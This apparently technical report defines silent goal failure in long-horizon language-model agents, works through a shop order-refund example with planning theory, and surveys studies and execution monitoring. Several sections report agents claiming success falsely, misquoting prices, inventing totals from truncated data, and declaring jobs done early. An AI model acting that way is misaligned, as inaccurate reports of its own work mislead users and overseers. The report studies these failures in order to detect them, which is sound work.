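# Detecting silent goal failure in long-horizon language-model agents: monitoring, replanning and evaluation

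## What counts as a silent goal failure

A silent goal failure is a run in which a language-model agent appears to have succeeded but has not achieved the user's goal. Few people watch every step of a long run, and users usually rely on the agent's closing message, so the failure can go unnoticed until it does damage.

An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is a piece of software, such as a database query or a function that issues a refund. The model only writes text. The code around it, called the harness, finds the tool calls in that text, runs them and returns the results, so it also controls what the model sees. The messages, calls and results of a run make up its trajectory. Long-horizon tasks take many such steps.

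### The orders example

A customer asks a shop's agent to cancel and refund every order that has not shipped yet, and to leave the others alone. The account holds five orders. Orders 1 and 2 have shipped; orders 3, 4 and 5 have not. The run goes like this:

1. The agent calls a tool that lists the account's orders. The tool returns a success status and four records, orders 1 to 4. Perhaps the shop's system splits long lists into pages and the tool fetched only the first. No warning comes with the result.
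2. The agent reads the shipping status of each record and picks out orders 3 and 4.
3. It cancels and refunds both. All the calls succeed.
4. It looks up orders 3 and 4 again and finds a cancellation and a refund on each.
5. It tells the customer that the job is done.

Order 5 is still open. In a few days it will ship, and the customer will have paid for it.

Someone reading this trajectory would find nothing to object to, and the agent even double-checked its work. It failed because the customer used "every" to mean every order on the account, while the agent applied it only to the records in the list. Looking up orders 3 and 4 again cannot reveal order 5, which is missing from that list.

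Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, recorded a close parallel in a testbed where they deliberately broke tool calls. An agent received only half the rows of a table because the read was truncated. It added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

### Three accounts of one run

There are three sources of information about how the orders job went. The first is the environment state, which is what is actually true in the shop's systems, where order 5 is open. The second is what the agent observed, which is four records and some confirmations. The third is what the agent reported.

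*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) puts this into notation, sorting an agent's actions into reads, writes and communications. A read *A* in state *E* produces an observation *O* = Ω(*E*, *A*), where Ω gives what the system shows in response. Only a write changes the state. A message to the user leaves it unchanged, however confident its wording. In the orders example, the state held five records but Ω returned four, and the agent's later actions followed sensibly from that observation.

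An agent's report can also differ from what it observed. Cao and his co-authors describe a run on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which the tool correctly showed that a passenger had paid $161 for a flight, but the agent told him $131. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, similarly distinguishes an agent's report from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

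### The definition

The goal condition is what must be true of the environment for the task to count as achieved. In the orders job, every order that was unshipped at the time of the request must be cancelled and fully refunded, and every other order must be unchanged. A run is a silent goal failure if, when it ends, the goal condition is not met but the signals that reach the observer indicate success.

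Those signals may be a closing message, a success status from the harness, a set of passing tests or a green light on a dashboard. When the signal is the agent's own claim of completion, the failure is usually called false success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund that the database did not record. Advani finds that such claims make up nearly half of the failures in some customer-service settings.

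The wider term is useful because it covers silent failures in which the agent makes no claim. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents eight weeks of incidents in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one incident, the call to the language model failed, and a fallback script sent the user leftover headings as the weekly review. The script, which was ordinary code, also recorded in its status file that the model had run, as it did every time, whether or not the call had succeeded.

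| | Success signalled | No success signalled |
|---|---|---|
| Goal condition true | Success. The agent cancels and refunds orders 3, 4 and 5 and says so. | Unreported success or false alarm. All three refunds go through, but the agent reports that it could not finish. |
| Goal condition false | Silent goal failure. Order 5 stays open and the agent reports the job done. | Honest failure or crash. The agent warns that the list may be incomplete, or the harness stops with an error. |

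*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) uses a version of the lower left cell that a program can compute. Its agents write code that builds mechanical parts. An attempt is a silent failure if the code produces a valid solid that the software can display (*v*), the agent explicitly claims that the part is done (*d*), and the part fails at least one check of its dimensions or features. The silent failure rate is Pr[*v* ∧ *d* ∧ ¬pass]. Because the definition requires a claim of completion, its silent failures are what this report calls false successes.

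The upper right cell gets less attention, but it is also a problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes verifier agents that reject results that already satisfy the task, so the system keeps working after the task is done.

### Neighbouring failures

An honest failure doesn't help the customer any more than a silent one, but it lets someone step in. If the agent had written "I found four orders and cannot tell whether there are more", a clerk could have looked. A crash also shows that something went wrong, though it gives less detail. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents mostly admitted it when their tools refused access outright, and were most likely to make up an answer when their tools returned partial data.

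Silent goal failure overlaps with hallucination, the production of false statements by a language model, but neither requires the other. Advani allows that false success can count as a hallucination about task completion. The orders agent, however, failed without inventing anything. It described four records correctly and drew the conclusion that most people would have drawn from a list with a success status. An agent can also misquote a price and still make the correct booking. *"Tiny" Silent Hallucinations in Agentic AI* uses "silent" differently, for false beliefs that steer an agent's decisions without appearing in its output. Such a belief can cause a silent goal failure, but it can also be harmless.

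Cao and colleagues define corrupt success as reaching the correct end state through violations of procedure. By their count, it makes up between 27% and 78% of reported successes, depending on the model. The passenger with the $161 ticket is one of their cases. The agent quoted him $69 for an upgrade, he agreed, and the system charged him $209. The run got full marks on the benchmark because all the changes he wanted were in the database at the end. Advani points out that corrupt successes and silent goal failures cannot overlap, because only corrupt successes meet the goal condition. That is true for any given goal condition, but if the condition also required charging the customer no more than he agreed to, the same run would be a silent goal failure.

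Goal drift is a departure from the assigned objective over the course of a run. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied it by putting agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio with an instruction such as minimising carbon emissions, then sending them news and emails that pushed for profit. All four models tested drifted to some degree. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift in newer models over 30 steps of the same pressure, though several did drift when they had to continue a run in which a weaker model had already drifted.

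Drift describes the path of a run, while silent goal failure describes its end, so either can occur without the other. The orders agent pursued the right objective throughout. A drifting agent may find its way back, and *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* notes that one that does not may never finish, which people notice. One of Menon and colleagues' results is harder to classify. After a change of objective, some models put all their new money into the right stocks but left their old holdings unchanged, and the score counted this as drift. It looks at least as much like the orders example, with a correct goal applied to only part of what it covers. In a related comparison, GPT-5-mini adhered fully to its objective once the instructions stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

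Silent goal failure, unlike deliberate deception, is defined without reference to intent. An agent that hides an open order and an agent that never saw it leave the customer with the same open order and the same message, so the definition covers both. This is partly a practical choice, since anyone with access to the shop's database can check the goal condition, but nobody can determine the agent's intent from it. Intent matters a great deal for deciding what to do next, but it is part of diagnosing the failure, as it is in older engineering work.

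### Older terms for the same problem

Engineers of reliable computer systems faced this problem long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure occurs when a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In the orders example, the fault is in the listing tool, the error is the four-record list that the agent takes to be complete, and the failure occurs when the agent delivers a job with one order missing. In this scheme, malice and deliberateness are properties of faults, while failures differ in other ways, including whether anyone gets a warning.

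A failure is "signaled" if a mechanism detects the loss of service and warns the user, and "unsignaled" otherwise. The mechanism can itself miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and these are the two off-diagonal cells of the table above. A silent goal failure is therefore an unsignaled failure accompanied by a positive sign of success. In this older literature, "silent failure" instead means that a system stops and delivers nothing, which engineers often want because a stopped component is easier to handle than one that keeps sending erratic output. The agent in the orders example is not silent in that sense, because it writes a polite closing message.

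A later idea, gray failure, comes closer. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) reports that in damaging incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, components seldom simply stopped working. It defines a gray failure as a state in which at least one application detects that a system is unhealthy but the system's own observer does not. In one type of incident, virtual machines lost their connection to the outside network, for instance through a faulty driver. The software managing them kept receiving heartbeats, regular messages indicating that they were still running, because these travelled by a local route that the fault did not affect. Recovery began only after a user complained.

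The success status on the order list is a heartbeat of this kind. It confirms that the tool answered, but not that the answer was complete. The analogy is imperfect because gray failure requires that somebody already sees the trouble, whereas order 5 is a failure as soon as the run ends, days before anyone could notice.

Wu argues that language models introduce a new behaviour, which he calls "fail-plausible". In his worst example, a logging bug filled a cache with HTTP error messages. A model assigned to find themes in that cache wrote a confident, fluent analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. The reader therefore received a false signal, rather than the missing signal that a conventional monitor faces in a gray failure.

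### Hard cases

The partly finished job is the easiest case to classify. The goal condition covers every unshipped order, so refunding two out of three does not meet it, and reporting completion makes the failure silent. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes this pattern in software projects that ran over many sessions: a later instance of the agent would see that earlier ones had made progress and declare the job done. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in. The two refunds still help the customer, and an evaluator may record them as progress, but the run is a silent goal failure unless the agent accurately reports what remains, much as a machine signals that it is running in a reduced mode.

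Goals reached by accident are harder to classify. In another of Cao and colleagues' cases, an airline customer wanted three passengers moved to business class for less than $1,000 extra. The full upgrade cost more than that, so the correct outcome was no change. The agent quoted a new total of $1,197 and assured the customer that the upgrade covered everyone, but that was the fare for one passenger, and three came to $3,591. The customer agreed, and the simulated conversation ended before the agent had called any tool. The run scored full marks because the reservation was unchanged, as the benchmark required.

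This does not meet the definition of a silent goal failure, because the goal condition was true. It is a corrupt success, and a real customer would have arrived at the airport expecting business-class seats. Anyone who finds that verdict absurd is objecting to the goal condition, which covered the database but not what the customer should know at the end. Luck does not change the verdict on a single run. If a clerk happens to cancel order 5 while the agent is working, the customer has what he asked for, although there is no reason to expect that to happen again.

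A goal can be achieved and later undone. Suppose the agent cancels all three orders and an overnight synchronisation with the warehouse restores one. The sensible default is to test the goal condition at the end of the run and treat the reversal as a separate event. But some requests, such as a cancellation, clearly require a lasting result. Huang and colleagues describe a storage server that repeatedly ran short of space, crashed, rebooted, looked healthy and received new data. A check straight after any of those reboots would have passed. When the result needs to last, the goal condition must include a later time, and a verdict of success is provisional until then.

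Unstated requirements cause the most disagreement about what counts as a silent goal failure. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, so a service can meet its written specification and still fail. They accept that failures judged this way can be "subjective and disputable". *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces of agents working on security-related programming tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which code passed its unit tests but broke security requirements. Such cases favour judging failure by purpose, since few customers would accept that they should have asked for secure code.

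A task description can leave the goal condition ambiguous. Rodrigues and colleagues had a mechanical engineer grade 81 parts without seeing the automatic verdicts. The engineer disagreed with the automatic grader on 14, and 10 of those came from a single bracket, whose description didn't specify whether an 8 mm wall stood inside the 40 mm base or was added to it. Both readings were defensible. Anthropic's test for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and that seems the right test here too. The goal condition should include any unstated requirement that every competent person would assume. If competent people disagree about a requirement, the task has two goal conditions, and it is misleading to report a silent failure without specifying which one the agent failed to meet.

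Some goals can't be confirmed from any record. Sometimes nobody logged the relevant fact, such as whether the refund arrived in the customer's bank account, so a silent failure can exist without anyone being able to show it. In other cases there is no agreed fact. Anthropic observes that experts can differ on whether a research summary is comprehensive, and the definition can't be applied until somebody fixes a standard. Both kinds of case should be entered as "unverified", but the table has no cell for that. An empty record is also poor evidence that nothing went wrong. Wu spent weeks on a backup that failed for 60 days while his diagnostic tools returned nothing unusual. The operating system had been blocking the tools too, and their empty output was recorded in the notes as normal.

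### Silent to whom

Whether a failure is silent depends on who is observing it and what they check. The failure in the orders run is silent to the customer on the day the run ends, but the customer notices it a week later when a parcel arrives. A warehouse clerk could have seen the problem at any time by looking at the list of open orders. Adding a check can therefore change whether the same run counts as a silent failure.

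Partway through their study, Rodrigues and colleagues found that some of their geometric checks were too lenient, so they tightened them and regraded 519 attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. Of the 48 silent failures in that set, 17 had originally been graded as passes. Wu's system had more than 4,000 unit tests, which kept passing through most of its incidents. About 70% of the incidents were caught by a person reading the output as a user would.

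It also matters whether a better check was available. Huang and colleagues distinguish gray failures that persist because the observer does a poor job from those that no single component could detect, because each has access to only part of the system. The failure to find order 5 could be either kind. If the listing tool also returns a total count, or accepts a request for a second page, the agent could have used that to find the missing order. If no tool available to the agent can return order 5, the agent could not have found it, and only an observer with a different view of the shop's records can tell that the job is unfinished.

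## Subgoals, and why completing them all may not achieve the goal

An agent with a long task usually breaks it into subgoals, intermediate conditions that it can bring about one at a time, and reports success when it has completed the last one. The orders agent had four: cancel order 3, refund it, cancel order 4, refund it. It completed all of them, but order 5 stayed open. Since around 1970, researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions, have studied how subgoals relate to goals. With their definitions, we can locate the orders agent's mistake exactly.

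### States, actions and goals

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a program that plans how a robot should move around and push boxes. The program represents the world as a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is at *a*" and "box B is at *b*". Each action has a precondition, which must follow from those statements before the action can apply. It also has a delete list of statements that may no longer be true afterwards and an add list of statements that become true. To push a box from *m* to *n*, for example, the robot and the box must both be at *m*. The action deletes those two statements and adds that both are at *n*. The goal is also a logical statement, and the program has solved the problem when it reaches a state from which the goal follows.

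Later work often restricts the statements to plain facts, which makes the definitions compact. In the notation of Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, an action *a* consists of three sets of facts, pre(*a*), add(*a*) and del(*a*). Its result in a state *s* is

Result(*s*, *a*) = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), provided that pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*,

and is otherwise undefined. A plan *P* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state *I* to a state containing every fact in the goal *G*, so that *G* ⊆ Result(*I*, *P*).

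The orders task needs two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancel(*o*) | active(*o*), unshipped(*o*) | cancelled(*o*) | active(*o*) |
| refund(*o*) | cancelled(*o*), charged(*o*) | refunded(*o*) | charged(*o*) |

At the start, all five orders are active and charged, and orders 3, 4 and 5 are unshipped. The goal is that orders 3, 4 and 5 are cancelled and refunded while orders 1 and 2 are still active and charged.

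STRIPS finds subgoals by working backwards from the goal. To make refunded(5) true, it must apply the action refund(5), which requires cancelled(5). So cancelled(5) becomes a subgoal, which STRIPS can achieve with cancel(5). Each time STRIPS applies an action that it chose for the original goal, it tests that goal in the new state rather than inferring success from the number of subgoals completed.

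All of this happens inside the program's model of the world. Fikes and Nilsson distinguish an operator, which changes the model during planning, from the routine that moves the robot. In the table, refund(*o*) makes refunded(*o*) true by definition, but calling a real refund tool doesn't guarantee a refund. In an earlier technical note, also titled *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain another simplification. An action's description names only what the action changes, and the program assumes that everything else stays the same. The program therefore doesn't have to prove after every step that an untouched box is still in its place, but it also misses any side effect left out of the description.

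The customer's word "every" is harder to express than it looks in the table. The goal above names order 5, but someone who had seen only four records could not have named it. STRIPS allows a general goal, such as "every unshipped order is refunded", but its theorem prover could not derive that from four records unless the model also stated that the account held no other orders. Many later formalisms build in an assumption of this kind. *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) defines one in which any fact missing from the state counts as false. The orders agent made the same kind of assumption when it treated an order missing from the list as one that did not exist.

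### Task networks and landmarks

Hierarchical task-network planning starts from tasks to carry out, whereas STRIPS starts from a state to reach. A task network is a collection of tasks with constraints on their order and on which facts must hold before, after or between them. The planner has a library of methods, each describing one way to break a larger task into a network of smaller ones. It keeps replacing large tasks until only directly executable ones remain, checking for conflicts along the way. In Erol and colleagues' example, a trip to Las Vegas includes travelling there and seeing a show. One method for the journey is to rent a car and drive, but the rental might use up the money for the show.

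Language-model agents often write plans in this form, as nested to-do lists. "Deal with the unshipped orders" becomes "list the orders", followed by "cancel" and "refund" for each one. Erol and colleagues point out that a task network's constraints need not include a condition on the final state. An agent can therefore complete every task in such a plan and still have no condition to test the result against. Their formalism also allows a constraint that a fact must stay true from one task until another, which a plain to-do list does not include.

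Landmarks are facts that must be true at some point in every valid plan. In the orders task, cancelled(5) is a landmark because no plan can refund order 5 without first cancelling it. Every goal fact is a landmark by definition. Deciding whether any other fact is a landmark is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, so Hoffmann and colleagues use approximations. They give the landmarks they find to a planner as intermediate goals, which often makes the planner much faster.

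Someone checking a run can tell that it failed if a landmark was never reached, for example if order 5 was never cancelled. But a run that reached every landmark may still have failed, because the definition only requires each landmark to be true at some point, not at the end. *The LAMA Planner* (2014), which describes a planner guided by landmarks, notes that goal facts achieved earlier "may have been violated again". Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes each landmark needs to be achieved only once, and that this assumption isn't always justified.

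### Three premises

"I completed every subgoal, so I achieved the goal" is a sound argument when three things are true:

1. If all the subgoals hold at the same time, the goal condition holds.
2. The agent really achieved each subgoal at some point during the run.
3. Each subgoal, once achieved, stayed true until the end.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply that all the subgoals hold in the final state, and with premise 1, it follows that the goal is achieved. A completed checklist is evidence only for premise 2, and items are often ticked off solely because a tool returned a success message.

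Premise 1 is false in the orders run. The agent achieved its four subgoals and none of them was later undone, but together they don't achieve what the customer asked for. *Enhancing Robustness in Language-Driven Robotics* (Garrabé, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a language model's plan can fail like this: a subgoal may be missing, or it may be described too loosely. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot has to plug in a charger, which works only if it holds the charger by the plug. The subgoal "grasp the charger" is too loose because a robot that grips the wrong part still appears to have carried out the step correctly.

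Garrabé and colleagues treat missing subgoals as the easier fault to recover from, because the next action fails. For example, a robot that tries to pick up an object without first moving to it gets an error. But a missing subgoal causes an error only when a later step depends on it. No later step of the orders job depends on order 5, so omitting it causes no error. The last items on a list, and items independent of the others, are therefore the easiest to omit silently.

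Premise 2 fails when an action runs without having its intended effect. Suppose a refund tool returns a success status when the payment provider accepts the request, but the provider rejects it an hour later. The agent has called refund(4), but refunded(4) is false. Catching this requires checking each step's effect during the run.

The classic example for premise 3 is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle named after Gerald Sussman. His doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), presented HACKER, a problem-solving program that improved with practice. The puzzle starts with blocks A and B on the table and block C on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the agent can move only one block at a time, from the top of a pile.

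Suppose the agent splits the goal into "A on B" and "B on C" and tackles them one after the other:

- If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table, puts A on B and ticks off the first subgoal. B now has to go onto C, but A is on top of it. The agent takes A off, puts B on C and ticks off the second subgoal. A is now on the table.
- If it starts with "B on C", it can do that at once, which leaves a pile of B on C on A. To reach A it has to take B off C again and then move C. It puts A on B and has two ticks, but B is no longer on C.

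In both cases the agent achieved each subgoal, and the two subgoals together make up the goal, but the tower isn't standing at the end. The solution is to interleave the work on the two subgoals by moving C to the table, putting B on C, and then putting A on B.

Tate (1974), in *Interacting Goals*, observes that STRIPS and HACKER could cope with some interactions of this kind because they allowed repeated attempts at a goal, though the resulting plans were often needlessly long. Repeated attempts work only if the agent checks the goal again and can redo what it has undone. Hoffmann and colleagues try to prevent the problem by ordering one landmark before another if achieving the other first would force the planner to undo it and then achieve it again. For Sussman's blocks, their rule gives the right sequence: clear A, put B on C, then put A on B.

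A version of the anomaly also occurs in office software. Suppose the customer received a discount for buying several orders together. The agent refunds order 3 in full and looks it up to confirm. It then cancels order 5, the discount lapses, and the shop's system takes back part of the refund on order 3. The check on order 3 was accurate when the agent made it. The description of cancel(*o*) doesn't mention other orders' refunds, so nothing in the plan would prompt the agent to check order 3 again.

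### Completed plans that fail

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, provide data on how often completed plans fail. They tested three open-weight models on four benchmarks: ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software; and Mind2Web and WebArena, which consist of web tasks. In one condition, the agent wrote a plan and then worked in a ReAct loop, choosing each action after reading the result of the last one. The agent could still see the plan but was not required to follow it.

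In another condition, the code around the model enforced one of four kinds of plan. A predefined plan stays fixed. A sequential plan allows the agent to revise the remaining steps after each one. A hierarchical plan hands subgoals to separate workers. In search, the system carries out several candidate plans and a judge picks the most promising run. On ALFWorld, the ranges across the three models were as follows:

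| Kind of plan | Every planned step completed | Task achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 100% | 55–66% |
| Search | 98–100% | 50–92% |
| Predefined | 54–73% | 52–56% |
| Hierarchical | 30–41% | 60–84% |

Agents with sequential plans completed every step in every run, but still failed between a third and almost half of the tasks. Agents with hierarchical plans left steps unfinished in most runs, yet each of the three models achieved more tasks with these plans than with sequential ones. Completing the plan was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Oota and colleagues count the steps that an agent completes within its budget, so their figures don't show whether a failed run had a poor plan or steps that never took full effect.

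Reading a plan in advance does little to predict whether it will achieve the goal. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate two models' plans on ALFWorld, and the correlation between a plan's rating and the task's success never exceeded 0.18. For DeepSeek-V4, sequential plans received higher ratings than search plans, but in those runs sequential plans succeeded on 64% of tasks and search plans on 91%.

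When nothing enforced the plan, agents often failed to follow it. They carried out their declared steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, depending on the model and benchmark, and in 42% to 68% on WebArena. They followed longer plans much less often. On ALFWorld, agents kept to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, to plans of six or seven steps in 5% to 21%, and to longer plans almost never.

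These percentages are rough because it is hard to tell whether a run followed its plan. The program that matched steps to actions agreed only weakly with two human annotators (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. An agent is also often right to leave its plan. Qwen3.6 followed its plan in 24% of ALFWorld runs but achieved the task in 54%, so at least 30% of its runs succeeded without following the plan. A closing message that lists the original plan's steps as finished is therefore weak evidence of either success or failure.

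### Who supplies the model

To find out which premise failed, someone needs a description of what each action requires and what it changes. A person writes the description in classical planning, but there are other ways to get it when the planner is a language model.

The language model can write the description itself. Garrabé and colleagues' system has a module that writes the expected outcome of each step in the plan, so that "grasp the charger" becomes a more exact condition on the robot and the world. They designed it for small models that run on local hardware, but the idea also applies to larger ones. However, the plan and the expected outcomes can share the same misunderstanding. The orders agent would probably have written "orders 3 and 4 show a refund" as its expected outcome. Both orders did show a refund, so checking that outcome would not have revealed the error.

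Alternatively, the language model can translate the task into PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. PDDL is the common input language for planning programs and describes actions much as STRIPS does. One file defines the available actions, and another lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. LLM+P uses this method, then has a conventional planner solve the translated problem. The planner's answer is correct for the problem it receives, so any mistake must come from the translation or from the information behind it. For example, if there are more than four orders but the problem file lists only four, the planner will return a correct plan for those four and omit the rest.

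### Hidden failures in kitchen plans

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) relied mainly on people. The team collected cooking instructions from two how-to websites, had GPT-5.4 extract and annotate the actions and objects, and corrected the results by hand. Their kitchen model follows PDDL's pattern and covers 77 actions and 262 objects. It also tracks changes that a cook can't see. For example, if raw chicken touches a cutting board, both the board and the next food to touch it become contaminated.

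Six language models then wrote complete plans for 100 dishes, which took about 27 actions on average. The prompt listed every action's preconditions and effects. A program executed each plan in the model kitchen and recorded an immediate failure whenever an action's precondition was false, for example when the agent tried to grab an egg while its hands were full. The program then checked the final state for latent failures, such as contaminated food or a stove left on.

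| Model | Error-free plans | With immediate failures | With latent failures | With latent failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 1 |

At most 17% of plans were free of errors, and up to 56% contained a latent failure. The last column, calculated from the others by subtraction, is a closer measure of silent goal failure. It shows the percentage of plans that would have run to the end without an error message and still gone wrong. This was at most 17%, because most plans with a latent failure also contained a visible one.

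That changes once the agent gets feedback. Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in a ReAct loop, in which the kitchen program returned the new state after each step. Immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98, and only 10% of plans were error-free. Of the 100 plans, 90 had errors and at most six of those had immediate failures, so at least 84 had only latent ones. The agent had repaired nearly every failure that produced an error message, so nearly all the remaining failures were silent. Lu and colleagues add that the extra actions in these repairs gave contamination more chances to spread.

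The most common cause of the latent failures was contamination spreading by contact, which breaks premise 3 because it makes a clean ingredient unfit after the plan has dealt with it. Other failures came from omitting steps that recipes take for granted, such as washing a dirty eggshell, or final tasks, such as turning off the oven. These break premise 1 because the plan never contained the subgoal. If the dinner is good but the refrigerator was left open, whether the plan failed depends on the goal condition. Harm that no later action could repair is more clearly a failure, and between 20% and 45% of plans had at least one failure of this kind.

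When Lu and colleagues prompted the models to predict each action's effects and check for hazards before committing to it, the share of error-free plans rose to 54% for GPT-5.4 and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that gain may come from the extra reasoning both models used in these runs, since the original runs in March 2026 allowed little or none. That limit also means the table probably understates what current models can do.

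The two parts of the prompt were also tested separately. Asking GPT-5.4 only to track the state cut immediate failures to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at 1.13. Asking only for the safety checks halved latent failures to 0.55. The full prompt lists hazards such as reusing a board after raw meat, and has the model check whether everything is in a safe state at the end. Much of the improvement seems to have come from telling the model what conditions a finished meal has to meet.

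### Letting a planner call the agents

If language models lose track of long plans, a conventional planner could do the planning and leave only the individual steps to the models. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues argued for this in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 planning conference ICAPS. In their travel-booking demonstration, a PDDL planner works out a sequence such as flight, taxi and hotel, and each action calls a language-model agent that looks up the available options and chooses one. The planner therefore doesn't need every airline's timetable, and the same agent can book flights, taxis and hotels with different instructions.

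Within the limits of its model, the planner guarantees premises 1 and 3. Its plan provably reaches the stated goal and doesn't destroy an earlier result without restoring it. Premise 2 still depends on the agents. Daneshi and colleagues expect the agents to fail, and distinguish failures where an agent books nothing and can try again from cases where it completes its step but breaks the plan. For example, it may book a different hotel because the planned one exceeds the budget, which the PDDL model doesn't include. Or it may book a taxi that reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in. The confirmation is genuine in both cases, so the system needs a separate module to audit the bookings after each step.

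Daneshi and colleagues present a demonstration without success rates and acknowledge that much is unsolved. Their planner relies on agents to learn the current state of the world, and the agents can get it wrong. In the demonstration, a language model even updates the PDDL file after each booking. A planner built this way would have made the same mistake with the orders, because it would have planned from the four records that the listing tool returned.

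A more basic objection is that many tasks have no usable model to plan with. When Lu and colleagues tried LLM+P on their 100 kitchen tasks, it failed on all of them before producing a plan. They blame the translation into PDDL, which could not capture the kitchen's implicit constraints. PDDL itself is not the obstacle, since their own kitchen model follows its pattern, but building that model took a good deal of correction by hand. LLM+P's failure was at least visible, whereas the language models served contaminated salad with no sign that anything was wrong.

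The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. A shop's order system has a small number of operations with known effects, and the table near the start of this section already covers much of what a model would need. Market research has no fixed list of actions and no agreed set of facts for describing the result. Between these extremes, a partial model can be useful even if no planner could use it. For example, a developer can write a rule that no order may remain both unshipped and active without modelling the whole shop, then check it against the shop's full database before the agent reports that it has finished.

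## Execution monitoring: comparing a run with what the plan expects

Every step on a checklist can be marked complete even though one never took effect or a later step undid its result. Execution monitoring checks for both problems during the run by comparing what the agent observes with what should be true at that point in the plan. The STRIPS researchers needed it early because a real robot carried out their plans, pushing boxes between rooms and sometimes running into objects missing from its map.

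### PLANEX and the triangle table

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes PLANEX, the program that carried out the plans. For each point in a plan, PLANEX works out which facts the remaining steps depend on. Fikes calls each of these sets a kernel. The calculation runs backwards from the goal. For a plan of actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and a goal *G* made up of plain facts,

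*K*ₙ₊₁ = *G* and *K*ᵢ = pre(*a*ᵢ) ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ \ add(*a*ᵢ)).

The last kernel is the goal. The kernel before an action contains that action's preconditions, plus everything in the next kernel that the action does not supply. If all the facts in *K*ᵢ hold and the remaining actions work as described, carrying out *a*ᵢ through *a*ₙ achieves the goal.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, store a plan and its kernels in a triangle table. The table below is one for the orders agent's four steps. Each row lists the facts that one step needs, and the columns show where those facts come from.

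| Needed for | True at the start | From cancel(3) | From refund(3) | From cancel(4) | From refund(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancel(3) | active(3), unshipped(3) | | | | |
| refund(3) | charged(3) | cancelled(3) | | | |
| cancel(4) | active(4), unshipped(4) | | | | |
| refund(4) | charged(4) | | | cancelled(4) | |
| the goal | | cancelled(3) | refunded(3) | cancelled(4) | refunded(4) |

The kernel before a step contains the conditions in that step's row and all the rows below it, but only from the columns for the start and earlier steps. Before cancel(4), the kernel is active(4), unshipped(4), charged(4), cancelled(3) and refunded(3).

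The table leaves out the requirement that orders 1 and 2 stay active and charged. No step makes these facts true, so they would go in the bottom row under "True at the start", which puts them in every kernel. If somebody cancelled order 1 by mistake, the monitor would detect this before the next step.

Before every action, PLANEX searches the kernels from last to first. If the last kernel holds, it stops and reports success. Otherwise it finds the latest kernel that holds and carries out the action that follows it. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS for a new plan. In the orders job, this would work as follows:

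- The refund tool returns a success status for order 3, but no refund goes through. Every kernel after that step contains refunded(3), so they all fail. The kernel before refund(3) still holds, and PLANEX issues the refund again.
- A clerk cancels and refunds order 3 before the agent starts. The kernel before cancel(4) already holds, so PLANEX skips two steps.
- The payment provider rejects the refund on order 3 after the agent has cancelled order 4. The later kernels fail because refunded(3) is false, and the earlier ones fail because active(4) is false. PLANEX needs a new plan, although a single refund would put things right.

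In cases like the last one, PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal. STRIPS can then look for a short detour, here refund(3), that leads back to the old plan.

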